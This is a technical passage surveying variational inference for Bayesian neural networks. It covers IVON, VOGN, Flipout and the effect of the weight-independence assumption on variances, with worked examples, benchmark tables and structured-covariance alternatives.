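The formula for δ also explains why the initial σ matters. With 1,000 inputs of size 1 and σ = 0.1 for every weight, the noise in the unit's input has a standard deviation of 3.2, which can easily be much larger than the signal.

Gaussian dropout multiplies each input to a layer by noise with mean 1 and variance α. For any single unit, this has the same effect as drawing each weight independently from a Gaussian with its own mean θ and variance αθ². Gaussian dropout therefore also uses a restricted factorised Gaussian, in which α fixes the ratio of each weight's standard deviation to the size of its mean.

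In a convolutional layer, the same weight contributes to many units, so their inputs are correlated, and drawing them separately would change the distribution. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that also works for convolutional and recurrent layers. It draws one matrix of weight perturbations, ΔW, for the whole minibatch. Each example gets its own random signs, +1 or −1, one for each input of the layer and one for each output. The example's perturbation of the weight between input i and output j is ΔWᵢⱼ multiplied by the signs of i and j.

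Gaussian noise centred on zero has the same distribution after a sign flip, so each example's weights are still drawn from q and the gradient remains unbiased. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but needs only 2,000 signs per example. Multiplying an example's inputs by their signs, applying ΔW and multiplying the outputs by their signs gives the same result as building a separate noise matrix for that example. The minibatch needs two matrix multiplications, one for the mean weights and one for ΔW, so an update takes about twice as long.

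The perturbations of different examples share the same magnitudes, so they are not fully independent and some covariance could remain. In every network that Wen and colleagues measured, this covariance was too small to matter, and the variance fell in proportion to 1/M.

### Natural gradients and VOGN

The 2015 algorithm has another weakness, which reducing the noise does not fix. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient from μ and ρ regardless of how much this changes q. Moving a mean by 0.01 hardly alters a Gaussian with σ = 1, but it moves a Gaussian with σ = 0.001 by ten standard deviations. Natural-gradient methods instead measure the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution. For the mean of a Gaussian, this means multiplying the ordinary gradient by σ², so uncertain weights take larger steps.

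Osawa and colleagues used a natural-gradient method called Variational Online Gauss-Newton (VOGN). Leaving out momentum and some stabilising terms, its update is

μ ← μ − α (g + δμ)/(s + δ), with σ² = 1/(N(s + δ)).

Here α is the learning rate, g is the minibatch gradient of the average loss at weights drawn from q, and δ is now the prior precision divided by N. The quantity s is a running average of the squared gradients of individual examples, used in place of the curvature of the loss. The update is similar enough to Adam's that Osawa and colleagues could reuse the initialisation, momentum and learning-rate schedules developed for ordinary training.

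On ImageNet, a dataset of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, reached 67.4% accuracy when trained with VOGN, against 66.4% with Adam and 67.8% with SGD, all in 90 epochs. VOGN was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.064 for Adam and 0.067 for SGD. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. An epoch took 76 seconds with VOGN instead of 44, because deep-learning software normally returns only the average gradient of a minibatch and VOGN needs a separate gradient for each example. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the slowdown was more than fourfold, and VOGN reached 84.3% accuracy against Adam's 86.0%.

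VOGN departs from the exact variational solution in two ways. It uses the same squared-gradient approximation as Graves, so it converges to the same wrong variance in the one-weight model. Osawa and colleagues also multiplied N by 5 on ImageNet and by 10 on CIFAR-10, arguing that random crops and flips enlarge the dataset. This has the same effect as raising the likelihood to the fifth or tenth power, a form of likelihood tempering that makes q narrower.

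### The IVON update

Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), which Shen and colleagues adapted from earlier work for use in large networks, needs neither per-example gradients nor the squared-gradient approximation. Each step goes as follows, with all operations weight by weight:

1. Draw w = μ + σε and compute g, the minibatch gradient of the average loss at w.
2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = g · (w − μ)/σ².
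3. Move the running curvature h towards ĥ by a small fraction r: h ← h + r(ĥ − h) + r²(ĥ − h)²/(2(h + δ)).
4. Update the mean: μ ← μ − α(g + δμ)/(h + δ), with a running average in place of g.
5. Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

The number λ is normally the size of the training set, so 1/σ² is the curvature summed over the data plus the prior precision. A weight that strongly affects the loss gets a small σ, and one that barely affects it gets a σ close to the prior's.

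Step 2 works because, if the loss curves upwards, the gradient tends to be higher when w is above its mean and lower when w is below it. In the one-weight model with y = 2 at x = 1, the loss has gradient w − 2 and curvature 1. At the correct solution, μ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the draw ε = 1 gives w = 1.707 and g = −0.293, so ĥ = −0.414. The draw ε = −1 gives w = 0.293 and g = −1.707, so ĥ = 2.414. The two estimates average exactly 1, which is the curvature. With λ = δ = 1, step 5 then gives σ² = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the correct variance.

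A single estimate can be negative, as in the example, and a negative h + δ would make σ meaningless. The last term in step 3 keeps h + δ positive. If H is the old value of h + δ, the new value is [H² + (H + r(ĥ − h))²]/(2H), which is positive whenever H is.

Bayes by Backprop uses nearly the same information as IVON, since its update for ρ also multiplies the loss gradient by ε. But it updates ρ with each noisy product, while IVON averages the products over many steps, typically with r = 0.00001. IVON also uses h both to scale the steps and to set σ, so it stores no more numbers per weight than Adam. It does not use local reparameterisation or Flipout. All the examples on one processor share a weight sample, and when training runs on several processors, each draws its own.

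The long average has a side effect. Shen and colleagues trained their language models for 100,000 steps with r = 0.00001, and after that many steps the starting value of h still has a weight of about 37% in the running average. The initial σ is therefore partly a choice about the final one. They varied it for ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the initial σ that follows from each starting value of h:

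| Starting h | Initial σ | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.033 |

The network that started with the widest weight distributions learned nothing. Its calibration error is the lowest in the table only because it gives every class a probability of about 10% and is right about 10% of the time, so calibration error can be misleading without accuracy.

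### Accuracy, calibration and cost

Shen and colleagues compared IVON with SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately. They evaluated IVON both with a single network at the mean weights and with the average prediction of 64 networks drawn from q. The table gives accuracy, with calibration error in brackets:

| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20, TinyImageNet |
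|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% (0.066) | 64.1% (0.278) | 46.6% (0.121) |
| SGD | 76.6% (0.038) | 74.5% (0.113) | 51.1% (0.020) |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.3% (0.035) | 74.5% (0.152) | 50.7% (0.020) |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% (0.022) | 75.1% (0.021) | 50.9% (0.060) |

SGD is the stronger baseline on images, and IVON's advantage over it is less than one percentage point on ImageNet. On the smallest network, SGD is at least as accurate as IVON with sampling and better calibrated, although Shen and colleagues state that IVON improves on the other optimisers across all datasets and metrics. The mean weights alone give most of the accuracy gain on ImageNet. Shen and colleagues suspect that training with noisy weights favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely increase it. Sampling mainly improves calibration, and on CIFAR-100 the improvement is large.

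IVON, a variational method, gave lower perplexity than AdamW on GPT-2 networks trained on 49 billion tokens of web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. It fell from 18.1 with AdamW to 17.9 with IVON at 125 million weights, from 14.5 to 14.1 at 355 million, and from 13.0 to 12.6 at 773 million. The improvement at 773 million weights is small, about 0.03 nats per token, but this was the first time anyone had trained language models of this size from scratch with a variational method and matched a standard optimiser.

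Shen and colleagues describe the cost as nearly identical to Adam's. ResNet-20 took 0.38 hours to train with either method, but the overhead was about 20% for the language models. The 125-million-weight model took 18.5 hours instead of 15.0, and the 355-million-weight model took 44.7 instead of 37.5. They attribute the overhead to sampling the weights and to code they had not fully optimised.

Prediction still takes a lot of compute. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained with IVON had an accuracy of 77.2% with the mean weights, 76.4% when averaging two samples and 76.9% when averaging four. Averaging a few samples was therefore less accurate than using the mean weights, and averaging many requires many passes through the network. The paper's alternative passes a mean and a variance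 through each layer, using formulas like those of local reparameterisation, and corrects the accumulated errors with scaling factors fitted on held-out data. It reached 77.5% accuracy and took 2.9 times as long as predicting with one sample.

### Uses and failures in 2026

IVON has recently been used to vary a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, which has little to do with reporting uncertainty. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that did better than the group's average more likely. A problem provides no signal if its answers are all right or all wrong. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature. This flattens the next-token probabilities but never changes their order, whereas noise in the weights can change it.

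Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, tested this on two models with seven billion weights each. Their best variant drew four sets of weights from q at each step and used each set to generate four of the 16 answers to a problem. It averaged 44.0% over six mathematics benchmarks on one model, against 43.0% for GRPO, the standard method, and 46.9% against 45.4% on the other. The standard errors were about 0.5 and 0.4 points, so the gains are modest. Using a single set of weights for all 16 answers gave 42.7% on the first model, slightly below GRPO. Training also took about 1.5 times as much wall-clock time.

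The results depended heavily on λ. On the first model, the best variant scored 44.0% with λ = 10⁹ and 41.4% with λ = 10¹⁰, but at λ = 10⁸ training collapsed and the score was zero. The ordinary ELBO would set λ to the number of training problems, about 17,000, which would make σ about 240 times larger than at λ = 10⁹ for the same curvature. This q is therefore best seen as a tuned source of exploration, and its width does not measure what the model has yet to learn from the data.

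It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning a separate σ for each weight. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that starting from the values of h that IVON had learned in an earlier stage of training made almost no difference. Fewer than 8% of those values had moved more than 10% from their common starting point. But when the researchers replaced the noise with fixed noise of the same size for every weight, the score fell below GRPO's.

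Abdennadher and Garner (2026) applied IVON to spiking networks in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*. Units in these networks communicate by discrete pulses, so a small change in a weight can abruptly change the output. On a 35-word speech recognition task, accuracy rose from 77.0% with Adam to 79.9% with IVON, and calibration error fell from 0.022 to 0.013. The two runs also differed in batch size and dropout, so the change of optimiser may not explain all of the improvement.

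They had to freeze the running statistics of batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using averages over the minibatch, because training was less stable otherwise. Shen and colleagues had already reported that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation and used a different kind of normalisation for ResNet-50. This matters because many standard image networks use batch normalisation.

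In another comparison, IVON generalised less well than last-layer Laplace, which trains an ordinary network and then fits a Gaussian to the weights of its final layer. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained small transformers to infer a rule of modular arithmetic from examples in the prompt. Last-layer Laplace gave good accuracy on new rules with new inputs across a wide range of settings, while IVON did so only when the training set contained the largest share of the possible inputs. With both methods, weight uncertainty dropped sharply when the network started to generalise. Since the networks came from different optimisers, the comparison cannot show whether the difference in accuracy came from the quality of q or of the mean weights.

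### A better search through the same family

VOGN and IVON, in the forms described here, give every weight its own independent Gaussian, as Bayes by Backprop does. Apart from a negligible effect of the positivity term, IVON's update stops changing q where the gradient of the ELBO is zero, so with the same Gaussian prior it has the same solutions as Bayes by Backprop. However, IVON reaches a good solution more reliably. Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with both methods from the same initial q. Bayes by Backprop reached 91.1% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.289 per test image, and IVON reached 92.7% and 0.219. Osawa and colleagues trained a network on ten versions of the MNIST task in sequence. VOGN needed 100 epochs per version, and a method built on Bayes by Backprop needed 800 for comparable accuracy.

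Other methods fit factorised Gaussian posteriors without gradient descent. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues, 2026) updates each weight's Gaussian by passing means and variances forwards and backwards through the network, with no learning rate to tune. On a regression problem with 83 weights, training stopped after a median of 16 epochs, and the predictive variance grew outside the range of the data. The largest network tested had 1,932 weights, far fewer than the networks trained with IVON.

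None of these optimisers estimates how the values of two weights vary together. Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest replacing IVON's independent Gaussians with a richer covariance as future work. Direct comparisons of q with the exact posterior are also rare. An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which the organisers had computed on hundreds of TPUs. But the winning entry was a mixture of several Gaussians from separate training runs, so the result is weak evidence about how well a single Gaussian would do.

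## What the independence assumption does to the variance

All the optimisers described so far search among Gaussians in which every weight is independent of the others. David MacKay rejected this family in a 1992 paper on Bayesian inference for neural networks, calling the diagonal approximation "no good because of the strong posterior correlations in the parameters". *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, a 2022 thesis, splits this objection into two questions: whether the posterior really has strong correlations, and whether a distribution without them could still be good enough. Both questions have exact answers when the posterior is a single correlated Gaussian, as it is in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

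### Two weights tied together by the data

When the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise is trained only on inputs of the form (t, t), each output is t(w₁ + w₂) plus noise. The data are therefore informative about the sum of the weights but not their difference, since raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged. The posterior is narrow along the sum and wide along the difference, so the weights have a strong negative correlation.

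For concreteness, let the noise variance be 1, the prior variance of each weight 1.9, and the sum of t² over the training inputs 4.74. Each weight then has a posterior variance of 1, and the correlation is −0.9. Writing Σ for the posterior covariance matrix, the predictive variance at an input x is

xᵀΣx = x₁² + x₂² − 1.8x₁x₂.

The variance is 0.2 at (1, 1), which resembles the training data. At (1, −1) it is 3.8, the same as under the prior.

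### The best independent Gaussian

Now let q have a mean m and an independent variance sᵢ for each weight, and let μ be the posterior mean. Apart from a constant, KL(q ‖ posterior) is half of

(μ − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − m)

plus, for each weight, the term sᵢ(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ − log sᵢ. The first expression is never negative and vanishes at m = μ, so the best q has the right mean. The derivative of the other term with respect to sᵢ is (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ − 1/sᵢ, which is zero at

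sᵢ = 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

In the example, both diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are 1/0.19, so each factorised variance is 0.19 instead of 1. The formula 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ gives the variance of weight i given the values of all the other weights. A q without correlations has this conditional variance as its whole variance for weight i. IVON's rule for σ² gives the same variance in linear regression, because the curvature it tracks, together with the prior precision, is the diagonal of Σ⁻¹.

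Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that the factorised variance never exceeds the true one. Let C be the correlation matrix of the posterior. The true variance divided by the factorised variance is (C⁻¹)ᵢᵢ. Since Cᵢᵢ = 1, this ratio also equals (C⁻¹)ᵢᵢ + Cᵢᵢ − 1, which is a weighted average of λ + 1/λ − 1 over the eigenvalues λ of C. That quantity is at least 1 for any positive λ, so the ratio is too. The ratio exceeds 1 for at least one network weight unless all the correlations are zero. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.1 and 1.9, which give 9.1 and 1.43. Their average is 5.26, or 1/0.19.

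### Nearly the right entropy, with every variance too small

A single variance describes one weight. Entropy describes the spread of the whole distribution, and for a Gaussian it is half the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix, plus a constant. Margossian and Saul show that q always has too little entropy as well, but that two effects partly offset each other:

entropy of posterior − entropy of q = ½ log(product of the variance ratios) − ½ log(1/det C).

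The first term is the entropy q loses because its variances are smaller than the true posterior's. The second is the entropy it gains by dropping the correlations, since independent weights spread over a larger volume than correlated weights with the same variances. For the two weights above, the terms are 1.66 and 0.83 nats, so q's entropy is 0.83 nats lower than the true posterior's.

The offset can be almost complete in high dimensions. Margossian and Saul analyse a posterior in which every pair of weights has the same positive correlation ε. As the number of weights grows, every factorised variance falls to 1 − ε times the true one, while the entropy gap per weight goes to zero. With 1,000 weights of unit variance and ε = 0.9, their formulas give factorised variances of 0.1, ten times too small, and an entropy gap of about 4 nats in total, or 0.004 per weight. The posterior is a long,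 thin ellipsoid with a variance of 0.1 along 999 axes and about 900 along the other. Because q has a variance of 0.1 in every direction, it matches the posterior along all but the long axis, which accounts for most of the variance of every weight.

For a Gaussian posterior, the entropy gap equals the KL divergence that training minimises, so the ELBO in this example is only 4 nats below log p(D). In a model with 1,000 weights, that would normally look like an excellent fit. A high ELBO is therefore weak evidence that the variances are accurate.

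Changing the objective does not remove the difficulty. Margossian and Saul found that minimising the opposite divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q), gives the correct variance for each weight but can make the entropy far too large. A later paper by Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), proves that such trade-offs come from the factorisation itself, whatever divergence one minimises. If the posterior has any correlations, a factorised q that matches the variances has the wrong precisions (the diagonal of Σ⁻¹), and the entropy conflicts with both in the same way. The two-weight example shows what each choice does to the predictions:

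| What q matches | Variance of each weight | Predictive variance at (1, 1) | Predictive variance at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (the usual objective) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Entropy | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Variance of each weight | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

Getting each weight's variance right makes the predictive variance ten times too large on inputs like the training data. Every choice in the table gives the same predictive variance at (1, 1) and (1, −1). Any factorised q would do the same, because its predictive variance is s₁x₁² + s₂x₂², which does not change when x₁ or x₂ changes sign. No factorised q is right at both inputs, so the error comes from the family itself.

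The result on shrinking variances has been proved only for Gaussian posteriors. Margossian and Saul also fitted factorised Gaussians to several non-Gaussian posteriors from applied statistics, with between 3 and 305 variables, and compared the fits with long runs of a sampling method. The fitted variances were too small on average in every model, though some individual variances were too large.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

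The table also shows that the usual objective overestimates the predictive variance at (1, 1) by a factor of 1.9, although it underestimates the variance of both weights. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens generally in linear regression. They assume that the model is correct, that the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ², and that the prior is spherical, meaning that the weights are independent with mean zero and the same variance 1/α.

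The eigenvalues of Σ are the posterior variances along its principal directions. The true variance of a weight is a weighted arithmetic mean of these eigenvalues, and the factorised variance is their harmonic mean with the same weighting. In the example, the eigenvalues 0.1 and 1.9 are weighted equally, so the true variance is 1 and the factorised variance is 0.19. The factorised variance is never greater than the true variance, but it is also never less than the smallest eigenvalue. In the direction where the exact posterior is narrowest, q is therefore at least as wide as the exact posterior. With a spherical prior, this is the direction in which the training inputs vary most.

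Odgers and colleagues prove that the ratio of the approximate predictive variance to the exact one averages exactly 1 over the principal directions of the posterior, so overestimates in some directions offset underestimates in others. In the example, the ratios are 1.9 at (1, 1) and 0.1 at (1, −1). They say they have no intuitive explanation for the result, but the algebra is short. The sum of the ratios equals the sum of sᵢ(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ over the weights, and each of those products is 1 because sᵢ is the reciprocal of (Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

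Their main theorem is about the average over the N training inputs, and it follows from the same fact. Because Σ⁻¹ = αI + XᵀX/σ², where the rows of X are the training inputs, the average predictive variance under any covariance matrix A is

(σ²/N) [Tr(Σ⁻¹A) − α Tr(A)],

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first trace equals the number of weights both for the exact posterior and for the best factorised q, so it cancels when one subtracts the two averages:

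average under q − average under the exact posterior = (σ²α/N) [Tr(Σ) − Tr(S)],

where S is the diagonal covariance of q. The right-hand side is never negative, because the factorised variances are never too large. The amount by which q shrinks the weights' variances thus determines how much it inflates the predictive variance on the training data. In the example, the total shrinkage is 2 − 0.38 = 1.62, and multiplying by α = 1/1.9 gives 0.85. Adding up the excess directly gives the same number, since each training input (t, t) contributes 0.18t² and the t² add up to 4.74.

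If test inputs come equally from all directions, q shows the usual underestimate of predictive variance on average. The expected predictive variance is then the trace of the covariance, which is 2 for the exact posterior in the example and 0.38 for q.

For a Gaussian posterior, a factorised Gaussian q underestimates the variance of each weight, the entropy and the predictive variance averaged over all directions, as is commonly said of variational inference. But q tends to overestimate predictive variance on inputs like the training data, the kind most models are given most often. The theorem covers only the training inputs themselves. New inputs from the same source will usually have some component in directions the training set did not cover, where q underestimates the variance, so whether the overestimate persists on them is an empirical question.

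### How severe it gets, and what temperature can repair

The excess grows when there are many weights and the data inform only a few directions. Suppose there are now 1,024 weights and the components of each training input are all equal. The exact posterior variance is still 0.1 along the direction of the data and 1.9, the prior variance, along all the others. The harmonic mean is then 1.87. For an input of length 1 in the direction of the data, the predictive variance is almost nineteen times too large and only slightly below the prior's value. For inputs perpendicular to the data, it is within 2% of the correct value.

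Odgers and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with 2 and with 1,024 weights. With 2, the factorised prediction was close to the exact one. With 1,024, they could hardly distinguish it from the prior, and its predictions on familiar inputs were far worse than those of a single best-fitting set of weights. They also prove that the predictive variance returns to the prior's as the number of weights goes to infinity, provided that the exact variance along the data direction stays fixed. This requires each input component to shrink as more are added. If the components kept their size, each weight would receive the same amount of information regardless of the number of weights, and its factorised variance would stay below the prior's. A later section discusses wide networks, where the usual scaling of priors has the same effect as shrinking the components.

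One remedy is to change the temperature T, which means raising the whole posterior to the power 1/T. A cold posterior has T below 1. In this linear model, tempering leaves the means unchanged and multiplies every variance by T, both for the exact posterior and for q. Cooling only the likelihood would also move the means, because the data would count for more relative to the prior. In the two-weight example, T = 0.53 gives q the correct predictive variance at (1, 1). At (1, −1), however, the correct variance requires T = 10, and cooling to 0.53 takes q's predictive variance there from ten times too small to nineteen times too small.

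The experiments show the same conflict. Odgers and colleagues averaged the negative log-likelihood of test data over 10,000 repetitions. On familiar inputs, the best temperature was below 1 with 2 weights and much lower with 1,024. On inputs perpendicular to the training data, the best temperature was above 1 with 2 weights and about 1 with 1,024, where q was already nearly right.

They then moved to curves and real data, using a model that is linear in a fixed set of bump-shaped functions of the input. With 16 such functions fitted to a wavy one-dimensional curve, the factorised Gaussian matched the exact posterior well. With 1,024 functions the exact answer barely changed, but the factorised intervals became much too wide. They then used 500 functions on several regression datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. They made a shifted test set by sorting the data on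 one input feature and splitting the sorted data, and repeated the experiment on 15 splits. For each split they found the temperature that brought the factorised predictions closest to the exact ones, under several measures of distance. This temperature was below 1 on the training data and on familiar test data for every dataset and measure. It was always higher on the shifted data, and often above 1. This answers the empirical question about fresh inputs, at least for models of this kind.

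These results also suggest one reason why cooling so often improves Bayesian neural networks. Other researchers have attributed the improvement to data augmentation, or to a wrong likelihood or prior. Here the model is correct and there is no augmentation, so the factorised approximation is enough to produce the effect. The approximation cannot explain cases where cooling helps a method that keeps the correlations.

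### What carries over to neural networks

If all the layers of a network except the last are fixed and the noise is Gaussian, the last layer is a linear regression on the outputs of the final hidden layer, so every statement above applies to it exactly. An input is then "familiar" if it produces hidden outputs like those of the training data.

Once the earlier layers have weight distributions too, several steps of this argument fail. The posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the best factorised q need not have the right mean, and training can move the means to places where q's noise raises the loss less. Predictive variance is no longer a sum of squared inputs times weight variances, because the weights of one layer multiply those of the next. The directions that the data inform also change with the weights, so a ratio averaged over fixed directions has no direct counterpart. The next section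 covers theorems about non-linear networks, whose conclusions are partly different and depend on the number of layers.

In the linear model, whether the weights are independent in the posterior also depends on the choice of coordinates. If x₁ and x₂ are replaced by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, the new weights are uncorrelated in the posterior and the factorised Gaussian is exact. In linear regression, a single rotation computed from the inputs removes the correlation. In a network, the inputs to later layers change whenever the earlier weights change, so no rotation chosen in advance will keep the weights uncorrelated.

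Odgers and colleagues ran one test on actual networks, which they describe as preliminary. They used IVON to fit two networks of depth 2, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512, to points from a sine curve. Both had reasonable mean predictions, but the larger network was much less certain where the data lay, as the linear theory predicts. They had no exact posterior for either network to compare with, and the width of IVON's intervals also depends on its settings, so the experiment does not show how much of the extra width is error.

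### Putting correlations back

A full covariance matrix would capture the correlations that the independence assumption leaves out, but for a million weights it has about 5 × 10¹¹ distinct entries, which would fill two terabytes at four bytes each. Methods that restore correlations can therefore keep only some of them.

One choice is a matrix-normal distribution, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix. For a layer with r inputs and c outputs, it has an r × r covariance matrix U for the rows and a c × c covariance matrix V for the columns. The covariance between weight (i, j) and weight (k, l) is UᵢₖVⱼₗ. To draw a sample, one multiplies a matrix of independent Gaussian noise by a square root of U on the left and of V on the right, then adds the mean. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, U and V together have about a million distinct entries, so they take about as much memory as an independent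 variance for each weight.

A Gaussian with a Kronecker-factored covariance has different restrictions from a factorised Gaussian, not just fewer. *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow* (2019) points out that this form shares parameters and cannot represent every diagonal covariance. The variance of weight (i, j) must be the product of a row factor and a column factor. For example, a two-by-two layer cannot have variances of 1, 1, 1 and 4, because the products along the two diagonals would have to be equal, and here they are 4 and 1.

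Louizos and Welling proposed the matrix Gaussian for variational networks in *Structured and Efficient Variational Deep Learning with Matrix Gaussian Posteriors* (2016) because they suspected that ignoring correlations made learning harder. They found that full row and column covariances took too much memory and computation, so they made U and V diagonal. The covariance UᵢₖVⱼₗ between any two different weights is then zero, although they write that this form still introduces correlations. As *The k-tied Normal Distribution* (2020) explains, the result is a factorised Gaussian whose variances share parameters. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights has 1,002,000 parameters in this form, compared with 2,000,000 when each weight has its own variance.

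The correlations in their method come instead from a small set of learned "pseudo-data" for each layer. These are made-up pairs of inputs and outputs, and the layer's distribution is conditioned on them as if they were observations. Suppose a unit has two independent weights with variance 1 each and one pseudo-input at (1, 1). If the pseudo-output is known exactly, conditioning fixes the sum of the weights, so the variance of the unit's total input falls from 2 to 0 at (1, 1) but stays at 2 at (1, −1). A factorised Gaussian always gives these two inputs the same variance. In practice the pseudo-outputs have learned noise, so the variance at (1, 1) stays above 0.

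On MNIST, with two layers of 400 units, Louizos and Welling had a test error of 1.15%, against the 1.36% that Blundell and colleagues reported for the same size. Their error was also lower than that of Graves's method on nearly all of ten regression datasets, and on the energy-efficiency data it was 0.54 against 2.65. In a small test with 20 points from a cubic curve, a network with ordinary factorised Gaussians fitted badly and gave very wide, noisy predictions where the data were, the kind of error that Odgers and colleagues later analysed. The network with pseudo-data did not have this problem, but the paper does not separate the effect of pseudo-data from that of having fewer variances to learn. A matrix-normal distribution is also a special case of a product of three weight matrices in which only the middle one is random, with independent entries. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) uses this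 to argue that deep networks can do without explicit correlations.

### Two variances for millions of weights

*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy et al., 2025) separates directions that the data inform from directions they do not, and leaves out nearly all other structure in the posterior. At the current mean weights, it splits the space of weight changes into two parts. The kernel contains the changes that, to first order, leave the loss on every training example unaltered, and the image contains the directions perpendicular to these. The approximate posterior has one variance for the whole kernel and one for the whole image. In the two-weight example, the kernel is the direction (1, −1) and the image is (1, 1), so variances of 1.9 and 0.1 respectively reproduce the exact posterior.

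The method never stores the covariance matrix. To draw a sample, it takes a random vector with one entry per weight and finds the part that lies in the kernel. This means solving a least-squares problem involving each training example's loss gradient. An iterative solver needs only products of those gradients with vectors, which automatic differentiation supplies. The remainder lies in the image. The method then scales each part by its standard deviation and adds the mean weights. Because the kernel changes with the mean, and finding it exactly would require passes through the whole dataset, Fadel and colleagues project onto the kernel of one minibatch at a time and mix in fresh noise at each step.

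They compared VIKING with IVON and with ordinary training that gives a single set of weights. The networks were a small one with about 220,000 weights for CIFAR-10 and one with 21.7 million for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Calibration error | Imagenette accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single set of weights | 82.4% | 0.075 | 85.2% | 0.084 |
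| IVON | 83.5% | 0.086 | 87.6% | 0.069 |
| VIKING | 87.7% | 0.041 | 88.7% | 0.077 |

VIKING was clearly ahead on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, its advantage over IVON is smaller than the variation between IVON's runs. IVON may also have underperformed here, because Shen and colleagues reported 92.7% for it on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, another small network. A last-layer Laplace approximation was more accurate than VIKING on CIFAR-10, at 89.4%. Its reported calibration error of 0.704 must be a mistake, because predictions with 89.4% accuracy and 94% average confidence cannot be that badly calibrated.

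Fadel and colleagues also found that IVON had learned almost the same variance for every weight on CIFAR-10, which they take as a sign that its posterior is inaccurate. But many variances may have stayed near their common starting value, as they did in Venkatkrishna and colleagues' language models, so the finding may reflect the optimiser's settings more than the family of distributions. VIKING's main disadvantage is that each training step needs an extra backward pass for every solver iteration, though a few iterations are usually enough.

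### Correlations through low-rank weight matrices

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, obtain correlations between weights with fewer parameters. They write each m by n weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A is m by r and B is n by r. Each entry of A and B has its own independent Gaussian, trained with ordinary Bayes by Backprop. With m = n = 1,000 and r = 15, this takes 60,000 parameters instead of two million.

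Two weights in the same row of W both depend on the same row of A, so they vary together. For weights (i, j) and (i, l), the covariance is the sum over the r columns k of

Var(Aᵢₖ) · E[Bⱼₖ] · E[Bₗₖ],

which is negative when the means of the two B entries have opposite signs. Weights in the same column are correlated through B in the same way. Two weights that share neither a row nor a column are uncorrelated.

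Toure and Stephens put priors on A and B, so they approximate the posterior of a different model, a network whose layers must have low rank. The KL divergence from their distribution to the posterior of an ordinary network with a Gaussian prior would be infinite, because matrices of rank r or lower occupy no volume in the space of all matrices. Any improvement could come from the low-rank restriction as well as from the correlations.

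They tested three kinds of network. A small feedforward one predicted deaths in intensive care, with the records of newborns as the shifted data. A recurrent one forecast air pollution in Beijing, with Guangzhou as the shift, and a transformer judged the sentiment of film reviews, with news articles as the shift. The table shows how well each method's uncertainty separated shifted inputs from familiar ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, with the number of trainable parameters in brackets:

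| Task | Low rank | Independent weights | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.802 (13,600) | 0.770 (44,800) | 0.738 (112,000) |
| Air pollution | 0.710 (47,000) | 0.492 (132,000) | 0.730 (330,000) |
| Film reviews | 0.640 (1.5 million) | 0.622 (19.8 million) | 0.657 (49.6 million) |

The independent-weight network in the table is Bayes by Backprop. The improvement over it is large only for air pollution, where its uncertainty did not separate the two cities at all. In the other two tasks, the difference is within the variation between runs. On familiar data, the low-rank transformer was more accurate than Bayes by Backprop (80.6% against 75.2%) and trained in 8 minutes instead of 23, but it was no more accurate than an ordinary network (81.2%). In intensive care, it was better at noticing newborns but worse at predicting the deaths of adults, with a negative log-likelihood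 of 0.433, against 0.401 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.300 for the ensemble.

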